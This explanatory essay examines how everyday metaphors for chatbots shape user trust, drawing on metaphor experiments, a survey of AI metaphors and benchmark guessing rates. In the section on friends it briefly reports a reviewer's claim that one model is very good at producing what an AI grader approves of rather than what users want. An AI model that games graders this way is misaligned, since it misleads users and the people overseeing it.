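# How everyday metaphors for chatbots shape user trust and calibration

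## What a metaphor does and what calibrated trust means

Few people who use chatbots know how they work, and many make sense of them by comparing them to something more familiar, such as a search engine, a friend, a tool, an oracle or a parrot. Psychologists and researchers who study how people use computers have asked whether these comparisons affect how much people trust a chatbot and whether they check its answers. They have less often asked whether people's trust matches how often the chatbot is right.

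Suppose two tenants ask the same chatbot, "My landlord is keeping my deposit to repaint the flat. Can he do that?" The chatbot replies that ordinary wear is the landlord's expense and that he has fourteen days to send an itemised bill. It is right about wear, but the deadline is wrong where they live.

Ruth thinks of the chatbot as a search engine. She expects the answer to come from a page somebody wrote, so she would check who runs the page, how old it is, and whether it covers her country. It may not occur to her that no page contains that sentence about fourteen days. Daniel thinks of the chatbot as a friend who happens to know some law. He expects it to follow the story of the quarrel, take his side, and admit when it is unsure. He would check whether it has understood him, probably by explaining the situation again. He takes its confident tone as a good sign, because a friend who didn't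 know the deadline would have hesitated.

Ruth and Daniel are invented, and whether real users differ in this way would have to be tested. But they show why a comparison might have consequences. Each has a reasonable routine for catching mistakes, learned from something other than a chatbot.

### How a metaphor carries expectations over

The standard account comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, whose 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By* founded conceptual metaphor theory. They argued that people understand abstract things in terms of more concrete ones, and that everyday phrases are evidence of this. For example, we talk about digesting information or finding a claim hard to swallow because we think of ideas partly as food. In the theory's terms, food is the source domain, ideas are the target domain, and the metaphor maps features of the source onto features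 of the target.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) favour an explanation of how people build this mapping that comes from research on analogy. When people hear a new metaphor, they look for similarities that line up between the two things. A search engine and a chatbot, for example, both have a box to type in and return text within seconds. Once enough similarities line up, people carry over other beliefs without checking each one, which is how Ruth comes to assume there is a page behind the answer. Daniel starts from other similarities (the chatbot takes turns and addresses him as "you") and carries over the goodwill and the hesitation.

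Any such mapping highlights some features of the target and hides others. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) takes an example from the economist Paul Krugman, who objected to talk of a deal that would "jump-start" the American economy. A stalled car needs one push and then runs by itself, so anyone who pictures the economy that way will easily imagine a short-term fix but struggle to imagine a slump that needs years of support. Comparing a chatbot to a search engine draws attention to where information comes from, but leaves out that the chatbot composes its sentences afresh. Comparing it to a friend highlights the exchange, but hides the fact that the chatbot's tone is weak evidence of how much information it has to support its answer.

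A metaphor is a description that a person can repeat without believing much of it. People act on their mental model of a system, which is their working idea of what it is, what it can do and when it fails. Metaphors influence that model, as do advertising, other people's stories and the user's own experience.

### Why a wrong answer can read well

Current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a network with a vast number of adjustable values that a developer has fitted to enormous quantities of text. Given the conversation so far, the model computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model further to follow instructions, reason through a problem before answering, and use tools such as web search, which makes its answers right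 much more often. Still, the same procedure produces both right and wrong deadlines. The training text contains many confident sentences about deposits and deadlines, so the model can easily reproduce their grammar, tone and legal vocabulary. But the deadline for a particular jurisdiction may appear rarely, or next to a different one for a neighboring jurisdiction, so fluency by itself is poor evidence of accuracy. A web search helps if it finds the right page and the model reads it correctly.

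People are used to relying on this evidence, however, because until recently anything that could converse at length was a person. Attributing human qualities such as intentions, feelings or understanding to nonhuman things is called anthropomorphism. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest calling the form triggered by language "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A reader perceives a mind behind coherent, responsive text, even though the evidence may not support this. They add that knowing one is talking to a machine may not be enough to prevent it. So a user can start out comparing a chatbot to a friend without anyone having suggested the comparison.

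When people perceive something like a mind, they tend to judge it as they judge each other, mainly on warmth (does it mean well?) and competence (is it able?). *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the metaphors Americans give for AI, applies both dimensions to machines. A machine can rate high on one and low on the other. Daniel's friend, for example, scores high on warmth however little it knows about tenancy law, but getting a deadline right takes competence.

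### The beast and the virus

Much of the writing on AI metaphors assumes that they change what people think and do. Cheng and colleagues support this with research in which, as they summarise it, describing crime as a virus led people to favour rehabilitation over punishment. They present this as settled, but the history of the experiments is messier, and it gives some idea of how large an effect to expect from a metaphor.

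In the original experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were identical. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the proposals into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, jobs, a search for root causes). Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that most students in both groups proposed enforcement, but the share was 74% in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor when asked which part of the text had influenced them most, and the rest mostly pointed to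 the statistics.

Four follow-up online experiments help explain the mechanism. Changing a single word was enough to produce a difference. Among 253 readers, the figure was 71% for those who read "Crime is a beast ravaging the city" and 54% for those who read "Crime is a virus ravaging the city", with the rest of the text identical. The difference disappeared when 236 people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text containing neither word. The figures for those two groups were 64% and 65%.

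In another of the experiments, 178 readers chose which of four issues to investigate further before advising the city. The police or the prisons were picked by 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group. The metaphor therefore affected what people said they would look into, although nobody actually did the research. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the text to the last, the difference disappeared. They concluded that a metaphor works by influencing how readers interpret what comes after it. If that holds for chatbots, a comparison should matter most when people see it before their first conversation, which is when experiments on chatbot labels usually present it.

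Their 2013 paper replaced the open question with a list of policies. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read the beast metaphor ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 31% of those who read the virus metaphor. Readers who could not recall the metaphor a few minutes later showed the same shift as those who could.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a third opening, "Crime is a problem", as a neutral comparison. They also wrote versions of the text without the other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that might have reinforced the opening metaphor. The first of their four experiments had 253 Dutch readers, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 American readers. They ran the fourth because the first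 three were too small to detect a small effect reliably. Readers ranked five policies, and the score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two. In the largest experiment, the beast group averaged 1.05, the virus group 1.09 and the "problem" group 1.10, which is essentially no difference. Reading about crime did raise support for enforcement. In the American experiment that measured opinions before and after reading, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15, with no detectable difference between the openings.

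A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, arguing that the scoring had gone out of date. Both teams had counted one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes combined with community outreach, as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 raters had put it at 59 in 2011, but 242 new raters put it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky
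counted that policy as reform and combined 526 new readers with 350 from the largest of the Steen experiments. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34.0% of readers given the beast metaphor and 29.6% of those given the virus metaphor. Under the old scoring, the same data showed a slightly higher share for enforcement among the virus readers.

They also ran an experiment without the disputed policy, in which 521 readers chose between street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. The effect size, measured by Cohen's *w*, was 0.09, and 0.1 conventionally counts as small. They also rejected "problem" as a neutral comparison, because raters thought it made crime sound much less severe (58 out of 100) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78) did. Replacing either metaphor with "problem" therefore also changes how severe crime sounds.

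It isn't clear how convincing this reply is. The new ratings do justify the new scoring, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after the null result was public, and a finding is not robust if its direction depends on how one of five options is classified. The two-policy experiment avoids that problem. Its result had a p-value of .039, meaning that if the metaphor had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about one time in 25.

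Studies by other researchers haven't strengthened the case much. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, report a successful replication with 115 participants. But the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, and only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. Scored as in the original study, it was not significant. *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) tested whether extending the beast or virus metaphor over more sentences strengthened its effect. With samples of 354 and 361 people, the data showed only trends, one of them for the policies that did not fit the metaphor.

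The experiments suggest that a metaphor can shift stated opinion by a few points under some conditions, and that the 18-point result was either an overestimate or specific to its time and audience.

Metaphors might influence people more when the topic is chatbots than when it is crime. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may have influence only when readers need it to make sense of the topic, and most people had some idea of crime before they read about Addison. A newcomer to chatbots may have little else to go on. But somebody who uses a chatbot every week has seen hundreds of its answers, and it would be surprising if one word outweighed them. The crime experiments are also an imperfect guide to chatbots because they recorded opinions about an imaginary city, whereas what matters with a chatbot is largely what people do with its answers.

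### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects the chatbot to be right or helpful. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and Cheng and colleagues used three survey items. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the chatbot's answer or advice. Daniel might say in a survey that he doesn't trust chatbots much and still rely on one when he writes to his landlord about the fourteen days. Measures of attitude can also overlap. Cheng and colleagues include being trustworthy in their description of warmth, so a link between perceived warmth and trust is partly a matter of definition.

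Verification, or fact-checking, means checking an answer against another source before using it. It is a behaviour too, and it depends on more than distrust. A person may check an answer from a chatbot they trust because the stakes are high, or leave a dubious answer unchecked because a mistake wouldn't matter.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own measure:

- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
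- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

The two rates have different denominators, so one can rise without the other falling. A careless user can both reject good answers and accept bad ones.

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how likely the chatbot is to be right, both from task to task and from answer to answer. Having the right level of trust on average is not enough. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user accepts 80% of its answers at random, the user's acceptance rate matches the chatbot's accuracy, but out of 100 answers the user will typically reject 16 right ones and accept 16 wrong ones.

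### Why less trust is not better trust

Suppose the same chatbot gives a more attentive user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. With no warning, she accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, so she misjudges 18 answers by rejecting 4 right ones and accepting 14 wrong ones. The table shows two ways she might respond if somebody warns her that chatbots make mistakes.

| | No warning | Blanket caution | Selective caution |
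|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Answers misjudged (of 100) | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| *d'* | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

If a study counted only the wrong answers people accept, both responses would look like successes, since overreliance falls from 70% to 40% either way. A trust questionnaire might well show a drop in both cases. But under blanket caution she accepts 6 fewer wrong answers and rejects 12 more right ones, misjudging 24 in total. If she had accepted everything, she would have misjudged only the 20 wrong answers.

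Counting errors this way treats them as equally bad, and often they aren't. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, blanket caution is better than no warning after all. That seems plausible for a question about drug doses but not for a film recommendation. Selective caution is better than either, however harmful each kind of error is, because she avoids the 6 wrong answers without rejecting any right ones.

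The bottom row of the table captures this difference. It comes from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. The idea is that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Her results then depend on two separate things: where she sets the threshold for accepting, and how far apart right and wrong answers are in her eyes. The measure of the distance is

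*d'* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller ones negative numbers. With no warning the shares are 95% and 70%, so *d'* is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. Under blanket caution they are 80% and 40%, which gives 0.84 + 0.25, again about 1.1. She has become harder to convince and no better at telling right from wrong. Under selective caution the shares are 95% and 40%, and *d'* rises to about 1.9. The dice-roller has a *d'* of zero.

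The threshold's measure, *c*, is minus the average of the same two *z* values. Zero means no lean, and a negative number means a lean towards accepting. The value of *c* is −1.08 with no warning, −0.29 under blanket caution and −0.70 under selective caution. Both warnings raise the threshold, but only the selective one improves discrimination. Both measures assume, as a simplification, that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and both are unreliable when there are few wrong answers to judge. With 20 wrong answers, one extra acceptance moves overreliance by five percentage points.

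A metaphor can shift a user's threshold for accepting answers or improve her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d'*). Calling a chatbot a parrot might make people less willing to accept any of its answers, including the correct ones. To raise *d'*, a metaphor has to help the user judge the answers or send her to a source that will. The search engine metaphor could do that for Ruth if it leads her to open the housing authority's website, where she can find the correct deadline. If she only assumes that a page supporting the answer must exist, she will accept the fourteen days as readily as Daniel does.

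## Which metaphors people use and what each one implies

Parrots come up often in arguments about chatbots, but members of the public rarely mention them when asked what AI is like. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 participants a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and told them that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking.

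To keep out chatbot-written answers, the researchers disabled pasting, had ChatGPT produce 100 metaphors, and threw out 276 answers that closely resembled any of these. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the team then merged by hand into 20. About a tenth of the metaphors didn't fit any cluster.

The largest cluster, at 10% of the metaphors, was tools such as calculators, engines and hammers. Next came brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%), robots (8%) and computers (7%). Friends accounted for 2% and gods for 1%. These shares are rough counts of what people had in mind, because similar metaphors sometimes ended up in different clusters. Parrots and oracles, for example, had no clusters of their own. Two answers that mention parrots or parroting were placed under "animal", along with dogs. The cluster nearest in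 meaning to parrots was "mirror" (4%), which includes echo chambers, mimics and a cargo cult that builds copies of planes and runways without knowing how they work. Among the oracle-like metaphors, fortune-tellers were grouped with genies (4%), all-knowing presences with gods, and the magic mirror from Snow White, which answers questions, with the other mirrors.

Knowing that someone thinks of AI as a teacher or a friend also doesn't tell you what kind they mean. One participant compared AI to a trusted professor who always has the right answer, and another to a relative who wrongly believes they know everything. Both count as "teacher". One of the friends is very knowledgeable but occasionally makes up details, which is a fair description of a chatbot's main failing.

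People aged 65 or over are about a fifth of American adults but made up less than 3% of every monthly sample, although Cheng and colleagues describe their samples as nationally representative. Roughly two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The question was about AI in general, so some answers are about image generators. That probably explains the painter metaphors and some of the thief metaphors (0.5%), which describe AI as tracing other people's art.

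### How to score a metaphor

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how human, how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound. For the human part they adapted a measure that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, had developed for research papers and news headlines. It relies on the fact that English uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. The procedure hides the word "AI" in a sentence and has a language model estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. The score is

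*A* = ln [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

"AI is a teacher" becomes "___ is a teacher". In an invented example, if the model gave "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.25 and "it" 0.05, the ratio of "he" plus "she" to "it" would be 11, and the score, which is the ratio's natural logarithm, would be 2.4. For "___ is a library", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, the ratio would be 0.05 and the score −3.0. A score of zero means the sentence suits a person and a thing equally well. In the survey, Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as anthropomorphic if it scored above zero.

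To validate the measure, two members of the AnthroScore team labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the score depends on the words surrounding a term, which don't always reflect what the writer believes. One of the high-scoring examples given by Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues says that large language models don't actually think. Sentences about thinking, including those that deny it, are usually about people.

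Warmth and competence scores are based on embeddings, which are lists of 768 numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers averaged the embeddings of words that earlier studies had linked to warmth, then subtracted the average for words linked to coldness, which gave them a direction running from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction, so it lies between −1 and 1. They scored competence the same way. "Shoddy thief" scores negative on both, a wise old friend who gives helpful advice scores positive on both, and an uncle who is right half the time scores as warm and incompetent.

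All 20 clusters had positive average scores for competence, and all except "thief" did for warmth. Clusters that sounded more human also tended to sound warmer (a correlation of 0.45), but the link was weak among individual metaphors (0.17). Sounding human had almost no relation to sounding competent.

### Changes over time and the link with trust

Over the survey period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those to computers, search engines and mirrors became less common.

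The direction of these trends is easier to interpret than their size. A score of zero on the warmth scale means that a sentence is equally close to warm and cold words, so if the starting average was near zero, a small shift would produce a large percentage increase. The monthly samples also consisted of different people. White participants made up 74% of the first sample and 63% of the last, and participants of other ethnicities gave more anthropomorphic and warmer metaphors, so some of the rise may reflect the change in who answered.

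After giving their metaphor, participants rated on a five-point scale whether AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe to use. The average of the three ratings was their trust score. Cheng and colleagues then predicted trust in steps, adding a group of variables at each step and recording how much more of the variation between people they could explain:

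| Variables added | Variation in trust explained, in total |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, month, use of AI tools | 12% |
| Which of the 20 clusters the metaphor belonged to | 15% |
| Anthropomorphism, warmth and competence scores | 21% |

The pattern was similar for willingness to adopt AI, where the total rose from 10% to 18%. In the full model, the difference in trust between the coldest and warmest metaphors in the data was 1.26 points. The equivalent difference was 1.23 points for competence and only 0.24 for anthropomorphism. Participants who called AI a thief trusted it 0.6 points less than their other answers would predict, though there were only 57 of them. "Brain" and "god" were associated with slightly more trust, and "search engine" and "mirror" with slightly less. "Friend" and "tool" made no detectable difference once the model included warmth and competence.

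These results show that a person's metaphor carries some information about their attitude that demographics and usage don't. But the metaphor may not shape that attitude. Someone who already trusts AI may choose a flattering comparison, and good experiences with a chatbot could produce both. The scores also reflect the reason participants gave for their metaphor, not just the noun. A reason like "Because it always has the right answer" nearly answers the trust question about accuracy, so part of the six-point gain may come from measuring the same opinion twice.

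The survey asked for the metaphor first, so the trust questions couldn't influence it. But writing that AI is a thief may have made people less trusting a minute later, and Cheng and colleagues list this kind of priming as a limitation. Priming would make the link between metaphors and trust look stronger than it is in ordinary life. It would also be an effect of a metaphor on trust, but the survey can't isolate that effect because it neither assigned metaphors at random nor included a group that skipped the question. The survey also can't show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated, because it didn't record people's decisions about particular answers.

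In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts, dated up to October 2025, from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of people interacting with a companion and sorted the companions into ten metaphorical roles. Support was the most common element, appearing in 73% of interactions, but other elements varied by role. Users sought knowledge in 49% of interactions with a "philosopher" and 40% with a "coach", while romance featured in 34% of those with a "soulmate". This suggests that the metaphor is related to how people use the companion, although they may well pick the role to suit the use. The study can't show how common each role is among chatbot users generally, because 62% of the posts came from one community, for users of the companion app Replika, and people who post about an AI companion are unlikely to be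 typical.

### How often current models guess

Whether a metaphor is accurate depends on the system it describes, and the systems have changed a lot since August 2024. One relevant fact is how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a "hallucination rate" as

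wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer, so "guessing rate" is a more natural name.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, guessed on 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra.

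Knowing a lot and knowing when to stop are separate abilities, and the benchmark's net score combines them by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and held back, or answered in part, on the other 10%. It therefore answered wrongly on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, a higher guessing rate than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. About 24% of Fable 5.1's full answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's, so somebody who accepted every full answer would be misled less often by Carbon but would get fewer answers.

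These are hard questions that test recall, and error rates on everyday questions, or with web search, could be much lower. The rate also depends on how it is measured. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51% on its own test, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of its calculation, so its figure is much higher than an error rate over all answers would be.

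A user's experience can also go out of date quickly. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong.

People use chatbots for more than recall. In 2026 AI systems proved major mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews new models, found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He describes this as high intelligence with low wisdom. No single metaphor can fit all of these models and tasks, but one can still be right about some of them. The table sets out what four common metaphors would lead a user to expect. Its entries come from common knowledge about parrots, oracles, search engines and friends, not from experiments.

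| | Errors | Sources | Novelty | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | It can't tell when it is wrong | Whatever it has heard | None | None |
| Oracle | Any mistake lies in how the asker reads the answer | Hidden | It reveals what nobody knew | Beyond human interests |
| Search engine | The page may be wrong or out of date | Pages anyone can open | None | Ranking and advertising |
| Friend | Honest ones, with a warning when unsure | Experience and hearsay | Advice to fit the person | The user's own good |

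### The parrot and its defenders

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) summarises the critique as the claim that language models manipulate linguistic form without reference to meaning. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin points out that this was only one part of a broader argument, which also dealt with the scale of the models, the origins of their training text, and the harm that human-like synthetic text can do. Lin says "parrot" became a folk theory when people detached it from that argument and used it as a complete account of what the systems are.

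The parrot metaphor is inaccurate as a complete account of chatbots. A parrot repeats what it has heard, but AI systems found proofs in 2026 that nobody had ever written down. The metaphor also implies that a chatbot will keep talking when it doesn't know the answer, but Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it can't get right. The metaphor is partly right about sources. A model's training text influences everything it writes, but a chatbot can also work from a lease the user has just pasted in or a web page it has just opened. Lin attributes the mistake to confusing next-word prediction, which is only the first stage of training, with what the finished product can do.

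People who defend the metaphor can reply that it was a claim about meaning, not a forecast about mathematics. A system can succeed at formal proof by handling symbols correctly, and the program that checks the proof line by line doesn't understand it either. They can add that the warning was aimed at readers, who tend to assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it and has grounds for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the sort of result that warning would lead us to expect. The parts of the 2021 paper about training data and scale also don't depend on how capable the models become.

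This is a good defence of the paper, but it makes the metaphor less useful. If a parrot can prove a theorem and also invent a deadline for returning a deposit, then calling a chatbot a parrot doesn't help people decide which of its answers to accept. The metaphor still supports the narrower advice that a confident tone is not evidence, which would have helped Daniel. But most people who hear "parrot" without having read the paper will probably think it means that the chatbot only repeats, which encourages them to be cautious about every answer.

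### Oracles

Visitors to the oracle at Delphi in ancient Greece put questions to the god Apollo, and a priestess gave his reply. In the best-known story, King Croesus of Lydia was told that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. The prophecy was correct, but Croesus misread it, and his attack destroyed his own empire. Alan Turing borrowed the word in 1939, when he imagined a machine that could consult an "oracle" for answers that no ordinary procedure could compute. Writers on AI safety use the term for a hypothetical system that only answers questions.

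In all these uses, the asker doesn't check the answer and only has to phrase the question well and interpret the reply. Some users treat chatbots this way, and one of the survey's participants compared AI to a god "because it knows everything". For factual questions this is the most dangerous of the four comparisons, as the guessing rates show. It also directs attention away from an easy check, because someone who believes in an oracle is unlikely to think of asking twice. The program picks each word partly by chance, so Lin distinguishes between the range of answers a model could give and the one a user happens to see. If Ruth asked her question again and got thirty days instead of fourteen, she would know that at least one answer was wrong. Getting fourteen twice would prove little, since a model can repeat a mistake.

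The oracle metaphor accounts for novelty better than the parrot or the search engine does, because AI systems have told mathematicians things that nobody knew. Mathematics is also where people least need to take an answer on faith, because a computer can check a formal proof. There is no such checker for an answer about tenancy law, so someone has to look up the law.

### Search engines

Survey participants who chose this comparison often named Google. One described a Google that pretends to be human and gives the top answers instead of links. That was a reasonable, if rough, picture of a chatbot in 2023, and it has become more accurate in one respect, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer and link to what they found. When they do, the expectations in the table mostly hold, and Ruth can check the page as she is used to doing.

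A chatbot can answer in the same format whether or not it has searched. Lin cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it. This confusion matters most when there is nothing to find. When a search engine has no good match, it returns few results or visibly irrelevant ones, so the user can see that the search has failed. A model that guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer will often return a complete paragraph instead. Even a chatbot that has searched can misreport the page, a mistake that people didn't learn to expect from search engines that returned only a list of links.

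Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine can also make people expect too little. A search engine can't read a lease and say which clause the landlord is relying on, or find the step where a calculation went wrong. Someone who only types in keywords may never discover that a chatbot can do both. Measures of reliance don't capture this underuse, because they count how often people reject correct answers and leave out the questions people never ask.

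### Friends

People make this comparison spontaneously. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and found that users credited it with understanding. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression soon wore off with ELIZA but doesn't with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that lasting longer doesn't make the impression better justified, and that improved performance may just strengthen the effect.

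Chatbot design also encourages people to see a chatbot as a person. According to So and colleagues, the interfaces copy messaging apps, so people write to a chatbot the way they text their friends. Replies stream in as if someone were speaking, and blinking dots make the chatbot look as if it is thinking while it computes. In January 2026, the page that greeted users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude warned that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes, but the warning was in the smallest type on the screen.

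Calling a chatbot a friend implies that it follows the user's story, which is fairly accurate. Current chatbots can keep track of a complicated quarrel with a landlord and fit their advice to it, which older search engines could not do. But they may not retain the details the following week. Lin explains that conversations don't change the underlying model, which works from the text of the current exchange and any notes the product has saved separately. Friends also tend to give better advice the longer they listen, whereas a chatbot's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, Freire and colleagues report.

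If Daniel expects a chatbot to admit when it is unsure, as a friend would, that expectation would serve him fairly well with Gemini 4 Argon but badly with GPT-6.2 Astra. He is unlikely to know which kind of model he is using, and a company can replace one with another without changing the app's name.

Comparing a chatbot to a friend is misleading about motive with every model. Developers train their models towards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Raters often prefer honest and helpful answers, so the result can look a lot like goodwill. But when the answer that would be rated highest is not the one that best serves the user, training favours the higher rating. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would approve of, which may not be what the user intended.

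### Tools, interns and blurry JPEGs

Cheng and colleagues prefer "tool", which they suggest may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". The word also has the advantage of attributing no motives to the machine and leaving responsibility with the user. But a chatbot fails differently from a tool such as a calculator. A calculator is practically never wrong, so anyone who gets a strange result assumes they pressed the wrong key. One participant compared AI to a very smart scientific calculator that needs the right input to give an accurate output, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer even to a perfectly clear question. Many current systems also carry out long tasks by themselves, unlike a hammer. Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence towards goals that people have set.

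People who use chatbots at work often recommend treating them as interns. The survey has no intern cluster, but some participants who chose "assistant" had the same idea, and one wrote that AI needs somebody to oversee it and ensure accuracy. The intern comparison helps by encouraging people to check the work, but it is less helpful about where to look. Supervisors check the hard parts of an intern's work because interns usually get the easy parts right. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra can manage the hard part and still misunderstand the assignment. An intern also learns from being corrected, whereas a correction to a chatbot affects later conversations only if the product saves it.

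In a 2023 essay, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, which the computer approximates when it displays the picture. Chiang suggested that a language model similarly keeps a compressed version of its training text and reconstructs the rest. This comparison explains factual errors better than the others do. It implies that a model will usually get a well-documented fact right but may replace an obscure one, such as a local deadline, with something plausible and wrong, with no sign of the error. Lin agrees that models compress their training text and sometimes reproduce passages word for word, but objects to treating all their output as copied. A compressed copy of the web from 2023 would not contain the proofs of 2026. Readers also need to know how image compression works to understand the comparison, which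 may be why it is more popular with writers than with the public.

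## Metaphors in news and product descriptions, and their effect on readers

Journalists and companies that sell chatbots rarely call them friends or parrots outright. More often they write that the AI "thinks", "wrote" or "learned", and readers have to work out what kind of thing does that. Critics argue that this wording makes people trust AI too much. Researchers have tested parts of that argument in two sizeable experiments and found little effect, although neither experiment measured whether people accept a chatbot's answers.

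### Human-like wording in the news

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They left out sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times. The articles cover the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

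The researchers then ran software that labels sentences with semantic frames, which are types of situations with set roles. A warning, for example, has a speaker and a topic. The researchers could use the role of the word "AI" to distinguish sentences in which the AI wrote something from those in which experts wrote about AI, without reading all 49,120 sentences.

A sentence counted as anthropomorphic if AI filled a role that normally belongs to someone who thinks or communicates. There were 190 such sentences before the launch and 1,011 after it. Since coverage of AI grew even faster, their share fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. Readers probably saw more anthropomorphic wording in total, but it made up less of what they read about AI.

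That count leaves out a lot because the software looked only for the word "AI". It didn't count human names, pronouns, or sentences saying that ChatGPT "claimed" something. When Ryazanov and colleagues looked separately at the roles ChatGPT filled, most of the common ones involved communication, such as receiving a request or replying to one. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because journalists began to write "ChatGPT said" instead of "the AI said". But the count also includes stock technical phrases, such as the statement that an AI can learn from discussions, which may not make readers think of a person at all.

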